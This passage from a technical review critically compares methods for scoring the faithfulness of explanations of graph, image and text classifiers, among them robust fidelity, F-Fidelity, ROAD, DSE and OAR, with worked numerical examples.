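The experiments used two synthetic and two molecular datasets, each divided by several properties into four ranges per property. This gave 56 training sets, and five-fold cross-validation turned them into 280 training tasks. For each task and each of four network designs, Zhang and colleagues trained ten models: an ordinary network, one guided by the known explanation, and one guided by each of eight explainers. They trained 11,200 models in total.

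With the known explanations and a graph attention network, the main results were all gains, from 0.01 to 10.58 per cent. These gains were larger than those from any explainer in the main comparisons. On MUTAG, most explainers helped somewhat, but Input × Gradient made the network worse in two of the four ranges. On the triangle graphs, many explainers scored exactly zero because their most common pattern was a path of three nodes. That path occurs almost everywhere, so no node counted as irrelevant and the penalty had no effect.

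The small gains are weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues test each network on three other ranges and report only the best score. Even if guidance had no effect, the best of three noisy scores would usually be above zero. The known explanations also lowered accuracy in some cases, for example with GIN networks on one of the molecular datasets.

A high score is evidence about causes in the data, which can differ from what a given network relies on. Suppose a network detects mutagenic molecules by a harmless side chain that most of them happen to share. A faithful explainer marks the side chain. A new network guided by that explanation learns to depend on the side chain and fails on molecules without it, so the explainer scores low. An explainer that marked the NO2 group, the real cause of mutagenicity, would score high even though it misreported what the original network uses. A chemist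 looking for the cause would want the high-scoring explainer, but someone checking whether the original network is safe to use would need the faithful one.

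## Removing only a random share, and fine-tuning once

Retraining makes reduced inputs in-distribution, but only for a new model, and the evaluator has to train one for every explainer. To use less compute, the evaluator can either remove so few parts that the original model still works on the reduced inputs, or fine-tune one copy of the model on randomly reduced inputs and use that copy to test every explainer.

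### Robust fidelity

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* takes the first option. For robust Fid+, the evaluator deletes each edge of the explanation S with probability α₁ and leaves the rest of the graph alone. For robust Fid−, the evaluator keeps all of S and keeps each of the other edges with probability α₂. Both scores are averages over many random draws:

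Robust Fid+ = average of [p(complete graph) − p(graph without a random share α₁ of S)]

Robust Fid− = average of [p(complete graph) − p(S plus a random share α₂ of the other edges)]

With α₁ = 1 the evaluator deletes the whole explanation, and with α₂ = 0 it deletes everything outside the explanation, so the scores reduce to plain Fid+ and Fid−. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 it deletes nothing, so no input is off-distribution, but both scores are zero for every explanation. The paper's experiments use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9.

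In the invented ten-bond molecule, the top two bonds had a plain Fid+ of 0.55. The table shows what happens to them with α₁ = 0.1, assuming that deleting only the second bond lowers the output by 0.20.

| Bonds deleted | Chance | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 |
| Top bond only | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Second bond only | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.55 |

The average fall is 0.046. Four in five draws leave the molecule intact, and nearly all the others remove a single bond. Badly broken molecules therefore hardly affect the score, but the signal is also much weaker.

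### What the propositions assume and prove

The paper has one proposition for plain fidelity and one for robust fidelity. Both are about an explainer that returns the correct motif with probability *p* and otherwise returns nothing, so a sound score should rise with *p*.

The first proposition assumes that every graph of a given size can occur, that edges appear independently, that the label depends only on whether one fixed motif is present, and that the classifier never errs. Under these assumptions, plain Fid+ minus Fid− ranks these explainers correctly. This is unsurprising, because no input is off-distribution and the classifier is always right.

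In the second proposition, each class has its own motif, and the classifier becomes less reliable with distance from typical graphs, following the earlier formula with δ. Under these assumptions, robust Fid+ minus robust Fid− ranks the explainers correctly as graphs grow, provided δ shrinks fast enough. The proposition therefore assumes that the classifier is almost always right at the short distances the test reaches, which is much of what an evaluator would like to know.

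The experiments are better evidence than the theory. The proof shows that a lower limit on the score rises with *p*, but the score itself can fall while staying above that limit. The proposition also covers only tiny removals. It sets α₁ to k/2n², where n is the number of nodes and k is smaller than the number of edges in the smallest motif. For the 25-node graphs of BA-2motifs, α₁ could be at most 0.0032, and at that value about 98 per cent of draws would leave a six-edge house untouched.

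### The test with spoiled motifs

The experimenters degraded known motifs by removing between 0 and 90 per cent of their edges, in six steps, and mixing in various shares of irrelevant edges. They measured the true quality of each explanation by its edit distance, the number of edges one would have to add or delete to recover the motif. Because adding edges can by itself improve a fidelity score, they compared only explanations with the same share of irrelevant edges. They averaged the results over 50 draws.

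The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the edit distance. The ideal is −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid−.

| Network and dataset | Plain Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Plain Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
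| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

For the GCN on MUTAG, plain Fid+ barely correlated with the damage, while robust Fid+ ranked the damage levels perfectly. Each correlation covers only six averages, so a perfect value doesn't mean the score is reliable for a single explanation.

For GIN on Tree-Grid, where the network labels nodes in a tree with small grids attached, every fidelity measure ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. The paper suggests that GIN generalises poorly when it classifies nodes. But it reports a test accuracy of 0.97 for GIN on this dataset, against 0.94 for the GCN, for which the rankings were not reversed. GIN may instead have relied on something other than the whole grid, in which case edit distance was the wrong standard for judging the explanations.

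The results also depend heavily on α₁. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation turned positive once α₁ passed about 0.2, so an evaluator who chose 0.3 would have preferred the worse explanations. The experimenters knew the motifs, so they could see that 0.1 worked. That check isn't available on real data, and the paper gives no other rule for choosing α₁.

Robust fidelity worked well on the BA-2motifs graph where deleting the whole pattern had slightly raised the probability of the correct class. Robust Fid+ was 0.169 for the pattern and 0.009 for a deliberately wrong explanation. The MUTAG molecule shows the method's limits. Keeping the accepted chemical group and nine tenths of the other bonds still lowered the probability by 0.303. Either the network relied on some of the missing bonds, or losing a few bonds anywhere was enough to disrupt its prediction. Robust fidelity can't distinguish these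 two possibilities, because it works only if small removals don't in themselves disrupt the network's predictions.

Because of the extra draws, scoring the known explanations on MUTAG with the GCN took 302 seconds, compared with 57 for plain fidelity. The average scores were already stable with ten draws, so an evaluator could stop there and save much of that time.

### Small removals and redundant parts

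Small random removals can miss parts that can substitute for each other. Suppose a network's output for "mutagenic" is 0.95 if a molecule has at least one intact NO2 group and 0.10 if it has none. Losing either nitrogen–oxygen bond breaks a group.

With α₁ = 0.1, a draw breaks nitrobenzene's single nitro group 19 per cent of the time, so the robust Fid+ is 0.19 × 0.85, or 0.16. In p-dinitrobenzene, the output falls only if the draw breaks both groups, which happens 3.6 per cent of the time, so the robust Fid+ is 0.03. Both explanations are correct and have a plain Fid+ of 0.85, but the robust score for p-dinitrobenzene is about a fifth of that for nitrobenzene. With more copies of the evidence, as in sentences that repeat the same sentiment, the score would soon be too small to distinguish from noise. Raising α₁ reduces this problem but brings back the unfamiliar inputs.

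### F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity*, a 2025 successor by Zheng and much the same team, points out two problems with robust fidelity. A model may be unreliable even after a slight change to its input, and removing a fixed share of a large explanation still removes a lot.

They measured the first problem by removing random parts of test inputs. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three models before and after fine-tuning on randomly reduced inputs. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, Boiler contains sensor readings for detecting faults, and SST2 contains sentences from film reviews.

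| Data and model | Version | Nothing removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Original | 73.2 | 56.7 | 41.8 |
| | Fine-tuned | 73.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Boiler, LSTM | Original | 80.1 | 67.8 | 61.5 |
| | Fine-tuned | 77.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| SST2, LSTM | Original | 82.5 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| | Fine-tuned | 82.7 | 80.2 | 79.2 |

For the image classifier, losing one pixel in twenty at random cost more than 16 percentage points, so restricting the test to small removals can't be enough there. F-Fidelity therefore adds a training step:

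1. Copy the model.
2. Fine-tune the copy on training inputs from which a random share of the parts, up to a limit β, is missing. The usual value of β is 0.1.
3. Score the explanations with the copy, using random removals as in robust fidelity, but never removing more than the share β of the whole input.

The masks in step 2 don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak the class as ROAR's masks can, and the same fine-tuned copy of the model can be used to score every explainer.

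Step 3 needs a cap. Let N be the number of parts in the input, s the number in the explanation, and α the share the evaluator intends to remove. Then:

Share removed from the explanation = min(α, βN / s)

Share removed from the rest = min(α, βN / (N − s))

In the second line, α is the share removed, whereas α₂ above was the share kept. For an image of 1,000 pixels with β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the evaluator can remove at most 100 pixels. If the explanation has 100 pixels, the evaluator removes half of them, or 50. If it has 400, half would be 200, so the cap lowers the share to 0.25 and the evaluator removes 100. For Fid−, the cap means the evaluator removes 100 of the other 600 pixels instead of 300.

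The cap keeps the amount of removal in the test in line with the fine-tuning, but the pattern of removal still differs. In fine-tuning, the missing pixels are spread over the whole image, while in the test they all come from the explanation or all from outside it. A hundred missing pixels concentrated in one object may still be off-distribution for the fine-tuned copy.

### Results on images, sensor data and text

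Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into a good explainer's scores to get explanations of known quality. They computed each metric at sparsities from 5 to 95 per cent, took the area under the curve, and correlated it with the noise level. Fid+ should fall as the noise increases, so the ideal correlation is −1.

| Images and explainer | Plain fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
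|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain fidelity and ROAR rated noisier explanations as better, and ROAR's ranking was almost exactly reversed. Only F-Fidelity had the right sign, but at −0.60 it still put several of the six noise levels in the wrong order. With LayerCAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM, F-Fidelity did little better than chance.

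One possible reason is that Grad-CAM marks a compact region, while adding noise scatters the top-ranked pixels across the image. Scattered gaps may disturb an image classifier more than one hole of the same area, which would give the noisy explanations better scores under plain fidelity. Fine-tuning on scattered gaps should reduce this advantage, and it did. The problem did not affect Fid−, on which all four metrics ordered the explanations perfectly in these tests.

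On the Boiler data, Fid− was the harder score. The correlations for the LSTM (ideally 1) were 0.22 with plain fidelity, 0.36 with ROAR, 0.53 with robust fidelity and 0.86 with F-Fidelity.

Plain fidelity was already near perfect on the two text datasets, SST2 and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). With LSTMs, its area scores matched the known order exactly on both. With transformers, the Fid+ correlation was −0.94 on SST2 and −1.00 on BoolQ. This fits the accuracy table, where the text classifier lost less than three points with a tenth of the words removed. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking this accuracy loss first and using plain fidelity if it is small. The advice is sensible, though a check with 10 per cent of the words removed gives little information about Fid− at sparsity 0.9, where 90 per cent are removed.

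F-Fidelity is also faster than ROAR. Evaluating two explainers on Tiny-ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. Each further explainer would add about 550 seconds with F-Fidelity and roughly 3,700 with ROAR.

### Reading the explanation's size from the curve

An evaluator usually doesn't know how many parts the right explanation should have. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, the F-Fidelity curve reveals this number. They assume that:

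- the parts of every input fall into tiers of importance, and each tier has a fixed size
- the chance of a correct prediction depends only on how many parts of each tier remain, and one part from a higher tier outweighs any number from lower tiers
- the explainer ranks parts by their exact Shapley values, so the top tier comes first
- the fine-tuned copy gives the right probabilities for any input that has lost no more than the share β.

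Let c be the size of the top tier. By the theorem, Fid+ doesn't fall as the explanation grows to c parts, and doesn't rise once the explanation is larger than both c and (β/α)N.

To see why, suppose 200 of an image's 1,000 pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter at all, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The score then depends on how many important pixels the evaluator removes.

| Pixels in the explanation | Pixels removed | Important pixels among them, on average |
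|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | 150 | 100 |
| 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 600 | 200 | 67 |
| 800 | 200 | 50 |

As the explanation grows to 200 pixels, the evaluator removes a larger number of important pixels. From 200 to 400, the evaluator removes more pixels, but the extra ones are irrelevant, so the score stays level. Beyond 400, the cap holds the number removed at 200, and irrelevant pixels make up a growing share of them. The evaluator knows the upper end of the plateau, (0.2/0.5) × 1,000 = 400, from having chosen α and β. The lower end, 200, is the size of the right explanation.

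Zheng and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, scaled so that the digit filled 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the image. The curves levelled off about where the theorem predicts, but they bent gently instead of turning sharply, probably because some digit pixels matter more than others.

The method needs a correct ranking. If an explainer mixes background pixels into its top ranks, the curve will bend in a different place, and the mistake can't be detected from the curve alone. Redundancy also violates the assumption about counts. In p-dinitrobenzene, the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds are equally important, but removing both from one nitro group leaves the other group intact, while removing one from each leaves neither intact.

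### A fine-tuned copy is a different model

F-Fidelity scores an explanation of the original model by removing parts of the input and measuring the effect on a fine-tuned copy. If the two models rely on different parts of the input, an explanation that is faithful to the original can score badly.

Matching accuracy doesn't show that the original and fine-tuned models work alike, and in some cases the accuracy changed. On complete inputs, fine-tuning lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 50.3 to 46.9 per cent and raised another network's accuracy on Boiler from 82.2 to 86.4 per cent. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a larger β made the fine-tuned model more robust but reduced how often it agreed with the original. Zheng and colleagues also show a few photographs for which Grad-CAM highlights similar regions in both models, which is reassuring but too small a sample to establish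 that the models work alike.

The most likely change is that, when the original relies on only one of two redundant features, the copy learns to use the other. If it does, a correct explanation gets a Fid+ of zero, as with ROAR. The flaw should be milder here, since with β = 0.1 each feature is present in at least nine out of ten fine-tuning examples, on average.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier proposal to train a separate model for evaluation. They instead trained the task model itself on reduced inputs, then explained, evaluated and used that same model.

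### Models trained to accept masked inputs

For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the original label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points. After this training, it made little difference whether they deleted words, masked them or blanked them out another way.

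This training brings the model's output on a reduced text closer to f̄, the average over realistic complete texts that contain the remaining words. The same remaining words appear with different labels during training, so the model does best by outputting how often each label occurs with them. This should reduce the off-distribution effect. But it also introduces the drawback of f̄, because the model learns to infer missing words from those that usually accompany them.

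Training on reduced texts changed explanation scores by a large amount. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words for each text and kept the set with the best Fid−. The ordinary model was slightly more confident on the best sets than on the full text, with a Fid− of −1.5 points. For the model trained on reduced texts, the same search gave a Fid− of 15.4. On BoolQ, the best Fid+ from random search was 55.8 for the ordinary model and 31.6 for the model trained on reduced texts.

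Hase and colleagues explain this by saying that an ordinary model easily jumps to full confidence or none on unfamiliar inputs, which lets a search find extreme scores. Backup evidence could also explain the lower Fid+ on BoolQ, but not the SNLI result, which therefore favours their explanation. A model that makes better use of leftover words should lose less confidence when only a few remain, and this one lost more.

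The masks in their training covered only a few levels. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended the idea to the full range. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with half of each batch intact and the other half masked, drawing the share of masked words for each masked text uniformly between 0 and 100 per cent. They report no loss of performance on 16 datasets, though training took longer and some runs on two artificial question-answering tasks failed to converge.

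One check was to mask every word. This leaves only the length of the text, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning matched that baseline, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

They also tested whether masked texts were in-distribution for the model, by comparing its internal activations on a masked text with those on randomly masked validation texts and computing a p-value. They repeated the test for each explainer, because masking the top-ranked words produces a different pattern from masking at random. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are in-distribution, since a statistical test can miss a difference, but most work on removal scores includes no such check.

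Madsen and colleagues score explainers with Recursive ROAR, but without the retraining. On SST2, gradients scored 40 per cent on the relative-area scale, against 26 under Recursive ROAR, although the two figures come from different models. Leave-one-out, which masks one word at a time and keeps the sign of the change, scored 171 per cent. Scores can exceed 100 per cent because some explainers separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and removing only one of the two can push the model to the wrong answer.

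The evaluated model is the one people would use, so the objection to evaluating a copy doesn't apply. But the developer has to build the model this way from the start, and the results don't carry over to an ordinary RoBERTa, which may rely on different words. The method also depends on a mask token, so it doesn't directly apply to language models that generate text from left to right.

### Adapting only the classifier

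A lighter remedy is to adjust only the last part of a network. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, using self-explaining graph networks, which highlight a subgraph and then predict from it.

When they fed such a network its own explanation, it often highlighted different edges the second time. They call this self-inconsistency. Giving some edges less weight changes the messages that nearby nodes receive, and the network scores edges from those nodes' features, so the scores shift. Edges in the planted motifs mostly kept their scores, while many irrelevant edges did not. Tai and colleagues use the difference to clean up explanations:

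New score = first score × (1 − η × change between the two runs), or zero if this is negative

With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.8 the first time and 0.3 the second ends up with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Cleaned explanations are also unfamiliar inputs for the network's final classifier, so Tai and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained the classifier on them for ten epochs (passes through the training data). They measured Fid− as the percentage of graphs whose predicted class changes when only the explanation remains. For the CAL network, built from GIN layers and tested on BA-2motifs, Fid− was 17.1% before cleaning, 17.6% after cleaning and 1.5% after this training.

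The explanations were identical in the last two measurements, so their quality can't account for the improvement. Tai and colleagues attribute the earlier loss of fidelity to distribution shift. The adapted classifier was also more accurate, at 99.8 per cent against 92.2, so part of the gain may come from having a better classifier overall.

The remedy doesn't always work. With GraphSAGE layers on mutagenicity data, cleaning raised CAL's Fid− from 2.0 to 6.0 per cent, and adapting the classifier raised it to 10.9 per cent, even though accuracy improved slightly.

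## Filling gaps with plausible content and weighting by likelihood

Fine-tuning teaches a network to handle reduced inputs, but it also changes the network. Other remedies leave the network unchanged. An evaluator can fill each gap with plausible content, so that the network gets a complete image or graph, or leave the gaps and give less weight to the outputs for the least likely inputs.

### Filling pixels from their neighbours

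In ROAD, their test without retraining, Rong and colleagues set each removed pixel to a weighted average of the eight pixels around it. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If a neighbour was also removed, its value is unknown too, so the evaluator writes one equation per removed pixel and solves them together.

In this invented grid of brightness values, the two middle pixels, a and b, are missing:

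| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | a | b | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |

a = (10 + 10 + 10 + b) / 6 + (10 + 10 + 80 + 80) / 12 = 20 + b/6

b = (80 + 80 + 80 + a) / 6 + (80 + 80 + 10 + 10) / 12 = 55 + a/6

The solution is a = 30 and b = 60. Rong and colleagues then add a little random noise so a network can't detect the filled pixels by their exact averages.

If the missing pixels had been two white dots, this fill would erase them completely, but if they had been part of the boundary between the dark and bright halves, it would restore a softer version of that boundary. ROAD is therefore much better at removing details that stand out from their surroundings than details that can be predicted from the surrounding pixels.

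The fill was meant to stop the shape of the removed region from revealing the class, and it made the test more consistent. The table gives rank correlations between orderings of eight gradient-based explainers on CIFAR-10.

| Orderings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, retrained classifiers | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, original classifier | 0.01 | 0.58 |
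| Retrained and original, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and original, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The last two rows support skipping retraining, since retraining hardly changes the ranking once the gaps are filled this way. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one explainer, less than 1 per cent of the time ROAR needed.

However, filled images can still be off-distribution even when the rankings are similar. When Rong and colleagues removed half the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the original classifier's accuracy was 15 per cent if the gaps were filled with a fixed colour and 46 per cent if they were filled by ROAD. A classifier retrained on the ROAD-filled images reached 68 per cent. It may have learned some new cues in retraining, but the 22-point gap suggests that many of these images were still outside the original classifier's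 training distribution.

Rong and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network, in which one network fills the gaps while another is trained to distinguish filled pixels from real ones. This narrowed the gap to 4 points (67 against 71 per cent). But without retraining, the two removal orders had a correlation of −0.07, so the more realistic fill gave less consistent rankings. The network also added new patterns to a dog's coat and produced artefacts when 90 per cent of the image was missing. They recommend the simple averages instead.

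This consistency did not extend to Food-101, their second dataset. With the original classifier, the correlation between the removal orders was 0.32 with a fixed colour and −0.03 with ROAD's fill. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and point out that the explainers' curves lie close together, so small differences can change how the explainers rank. That is fair, but the main evidence that ROAD makes the two orders agree then comes from CIFAR-10. Agreement is also only indirect evidence of correctness, because the two orders test different parts of a ranking.

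### Completing a subgraph

A bond is either there or not, so an evaluator can't fill a hole in a molecule with an average of the surrounding bonds. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* proposes DSE (Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation), in which a generative model completes the explanation into a whole graph. The shift from whole graphs to fragments distorts the raw output, and the paper's causal argument for avoiding this has three steps:

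1. The usual cure is to compare cases with the same amount of shift, but nobody can measure the shift.
2. The evaluator can go through an intermediate step instead. The subgraph determines which whole graphs are likely, and the whole graph determines the prediction. If the completed graphs follow the data distribution, the shift no longer affects them.
3. The evaluator therefore generates many completions, runs the network on each and averages the outputs.

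Causal inference researchers call this a front-door adjustment. The paper's formula also corrects for the choice of subgraph, but this correction should make no difference because a fixed network's output depends only on the graph it receives. Without it, the formula estimates f̄, the average output over realistic graphs that contain the subgraph.

One of the paper's examples is a negative film review converted to a graph. The explanation included "weak" and the link between "n't" and "funny". Given only this explanation, the model assigned "negative" a probability of just 0.385. The average probability over 50 completions was 0.913, which seems much more reasonable for those words.

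The completions were less successful on TR3, a synthetic dataset of random trees, each classified by the motif attached to it (a house, a cycle or a "crane"). Whole graphs scored 0.96 on average, the motifs alone 0.44, and the completed motifs 0.60. A perfect generator should have brought the score back to about 0.96, since every realistic graph with a house belongs to the house class. By that standard, DSE recovered about a third of the loss.

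Some of that recovery may come from information about the class that the generator lets into the completion, which would benefit poor explanations too. The information could enter through the generator's training or its input. The generator learns by restoring edges deleted at random from real graphs, but its training also includes a term that pulls together the internal representations of graphs from the same class. Without this term, the gain on TR3 fell from 0.165 to 0.068. The generator, as the paper defines it, also takes the full graph as input along with the subgraph.

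Even so, DSE ranked six explainers in almost the same order as precision did, where precision is the share of an explanation's edges that are correct. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.943 on both TR3 and the digit graphs of MNIST superpixels, compared with 0.011 and −0.142 for plain removal. But on the digits, DSE's scores for all six explainers were between 10.8 and 12.3 per cent, hardly above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits. For single explanations, score and precision were only weakly related. For GNNExplainer on the digits, the correlation was 0.17 with DSE and −0.11 with plain removal.

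### When the completion supplies the evidence

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, object that a generator also learns the coincidences in its data. In their example, chlorine doesn't cause mutagenicity, but in the mutagenicity data it occurs together with an amino group (NH2), which does. If an explainer wrongly returns the carbon–chlorine bond, the generator is likely to add an amino group. The network then detects the amino group, and the evaluation wrongly attributes its effect to the chlorine.

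Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives 0.95 to molecules with an amino group and 0.10 to all others, and that 90 per cent of realistic molecules with chlorine also have the group. The network's average output over completions of the chlorine fragment is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.87. Chlorine therefore looks like a nearly sufficient explanation, even though the network ignores it.

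A better generator wouldn't help, because 0.87 is the correct value of f̄. The same problem occurs in the two-input model of Janzing and colleagues, where an unused input got credit because it carried information about the one in use. DSE may avoid this error, because the paper lists as a limitation that its generator works only with the nodes already in the explanation, which would rule out adding an amino group. But the method is meant to rebuild a molecule around a lone NO2 group, and the same limitation would rule that out too.

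Completion can also make a correct explanation look bad. Picard and colleagues take the well-known case of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explainer ranks the snow first. When the evaluator removes the snow, the rest of the image still suggests a husky in winter, so an image generator fills the gap with snow and the classifier's output barely changes. If another explainer ranks the dog first, the generator replaces the dog with snow and the classifier still predicts "husky", so the removal score doesn't distinguish the faithful explanation from the wrong one.

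### Diffusion models and other recent generators

Newer image generators produce far more convincing fills. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions, and avoids the husky problem by specifying what the fill should show. If a classifier's top prediction is "cat" and its second is "dog", Stable Diffusion repaints the top-ranked patches with the prompt "dog", and the explanation gets credit only if the prediction changes to "dog". A change to "jigsaw puzzle", which cruder replacements sometimes cause, doesn't count.

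The method covers only classes that Stable Diffusion can draw. It repaints whole 16-by-16-pixel patches because the generator handles scattered single pixels poorly, and it stops at half the image because beyond that the generator often just adds a second object. A weighting step checks whether the evidence for "dog" lies in the repainted area, but this is somewhat circular because the step uses the explainer under test to locate that evidence.

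On convolutional networks, tests that deleted, blurred or averaged pixels all ranked SmoothGrad first, while the new metric ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad first. According to the paper, this is because SmoothGrad's scattered maps produce stranger images under the older tests. That may be right, but the new test could have the opposite bias, since it is easier to paint a dog into one compact region than into many small ones. The metric also agreed better with people's preferences, which is evidence of plausibility but little evidence of faithfulness.

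*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applies a similar test to text. A language model fine-tuned as an editor rewrites the words an explainer ranks highest, to try to change another model's prediction. The test rates an explainer as more faithful when the editor needs fewer changes to succeed.

A generator can produce a realistic image and still alter the evidence in it. Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, asked OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to remove labels from 200 X-rays of children's hands while preserving the anatomy. On the edited images, a bone-age model's average error rose from 6.3 to 30.1 months. The generator had made the bones look more mature, for example by fusing growth plates. The study did not test explanations, and it let the generator edit the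 whole image. An evaluator could avoid much of this damage by restoring the original pixels outside the removed region, but the generator could still add natural-looking signs of age inside it.

For graphs, researchers have so far used diffusion models mainly to produce explanations. *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2025) uses one to generate realistic graphs that differ slightly from the original and change the prediction. An evaluator could adapt such a model to complete subgraphs. It might complete them better than DSE's generator does, but it would still reproduce the link between chlorine and amino groups.

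*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026) gives a reason to test such generators against simpler alternatives. It studies versions of Integrated Gradients that follow a path of generated images instead of fading in from black. On three datasets with two classifiers each, a straight path from random noise did as well as the generated paths or better. Earlier papers had credited the generator with the improvement, but they had changed the starting image and the path together. The comparison relies partly on deletion and insertion scores, so it shares their problems. Still, a generative fill used for evaluation needs to be compared with a simpler one, such as ROAD's averages or random noise.

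### Weighting graphs by how typical they are

Fang and colleagues avoid generating anything. Their method, OAR (OOD-resistant Adversarial Robustness), starts from the idea of an attack. If an explanation contains everything the network relies on, an attacker who can change only the other edges should find it hard to flip the prediction. The smallest number of changes that succeeds would be a natural score, but it is hard to find, and sometimes no attack succeeds at all. Fang and colleagues therefore make random changes and measure the output:

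1. Train a graph autoencoder on the same data as the network. It compresses every node into a short list of numbers, then predicts from each pair of lists whether an edge connects the two nodes.
2. Keep the explanation fixed and delete a set number of other edges at random. Repeat this to get many altered graphs.
3. Run the network on each altered graph and note the probability of the original class.
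4. Run the autoencoder on each altered graph and note its reconstruction loss, which is high when it predicts the edges badly.
5. Average the probabilities, weighting each by one divided by its loss.

A higher score is better. Here is an invented case with three altered graphs:

| Altered graph | Network's output | Reconstruction loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses an outer bond | 0.90 | 1 | 0.625 |
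| Loses a different outer bond | 0.80 | 2 | 0.3125 |
| Has a broken ring | 0.20 | 10 | 0.0625 |

The plain average is 0.63 and the weighted average is 0.83, because the broken ring gets very little weight. An evaluator wants this if the output is low because the molecule is strange. But if the network relies on the ring, the weighting hides this and makes an explanation without the ring look better than it is.

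SimOAR is a simpler version that omits the autoencoder, deletes only a small share of the edges, and takes a plain average. For explanations of the same size, its score is nearly the same as the robust Fid− score, except that higher is better.

Fang and colleagues tested the scores on BA3 and TR3, which have planted motifs, and on MNIST-sp and MUTAG. They ranked six explainers by recall, the share of the correct edges that an explanation contains, and checked how well each score reproduced that ranking.

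| Score | BA3 | TR3 | MNIST-sp | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| DSE | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| OAR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| SimOAR | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The paper calls these figures Kendall correlations, but they match the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that each score put in the right order. Guessing would therefore give about 0.5. (The printed formula divides by 21 instead of 15, so it could never reach 1.) A random ordering of six explainers gets at least 11 pairs right, or 0.73, about one time in seven, so plain removal's best results here could easily be luck. A random ordering gets 14 or more right less than 1 per cent of the time.

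Some of the printed ranks don't match the printed scores. Recomputing the MNIST-sp column from the scores gives 0.27 for both plain removal and DSE, 0.87 for OAR and 1.00 for SimOAR. These corrections don't change the overall result.

Six explainers are still very few, and DSE's results differed sharply between two tests that each used a small set. In its original test on MNIST superpixels, DSE put 14 of 15 pairs in the right order. Fang and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on DSE, found only 3 of 15. The two tests had four explainers in common, and one used precision where the other used recall. If such differences can change DSE's results this much, OAR's near-perfect results might not hold with different explainers either.

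Fang and colleagues addressed this by also scoring random subgraphs that contained a chosen share of the correct edges. The scores from OAR and SimOAR rose with that share, while those from plain removal and DSE fell when the share was high. Agreement on individual explanations was much weaker. On four node-classification datasets, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.56 for OAR and from 0.30 to 0.41 for plain removal. If these figures are also shares of correctly ordered pairs, OAR is close to chance, although ties in recall may have lowered them.

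Fang and colleagues also concede that the edges they count as correct might not match how the network decides.

Scoring one explanation took 0.10 to 0.15 milliseconds with plain removal, 0.65 to 1.03 with SimOAR, 1.16 to 1.78 with OAR and 1.60 to 2.12 with DSE, depending on the dataset. The OAR figures apparently leave out the time spent training the autoencoder, which was 93.7 per cent of the total on MNIST-sp.

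### Trusting a second model

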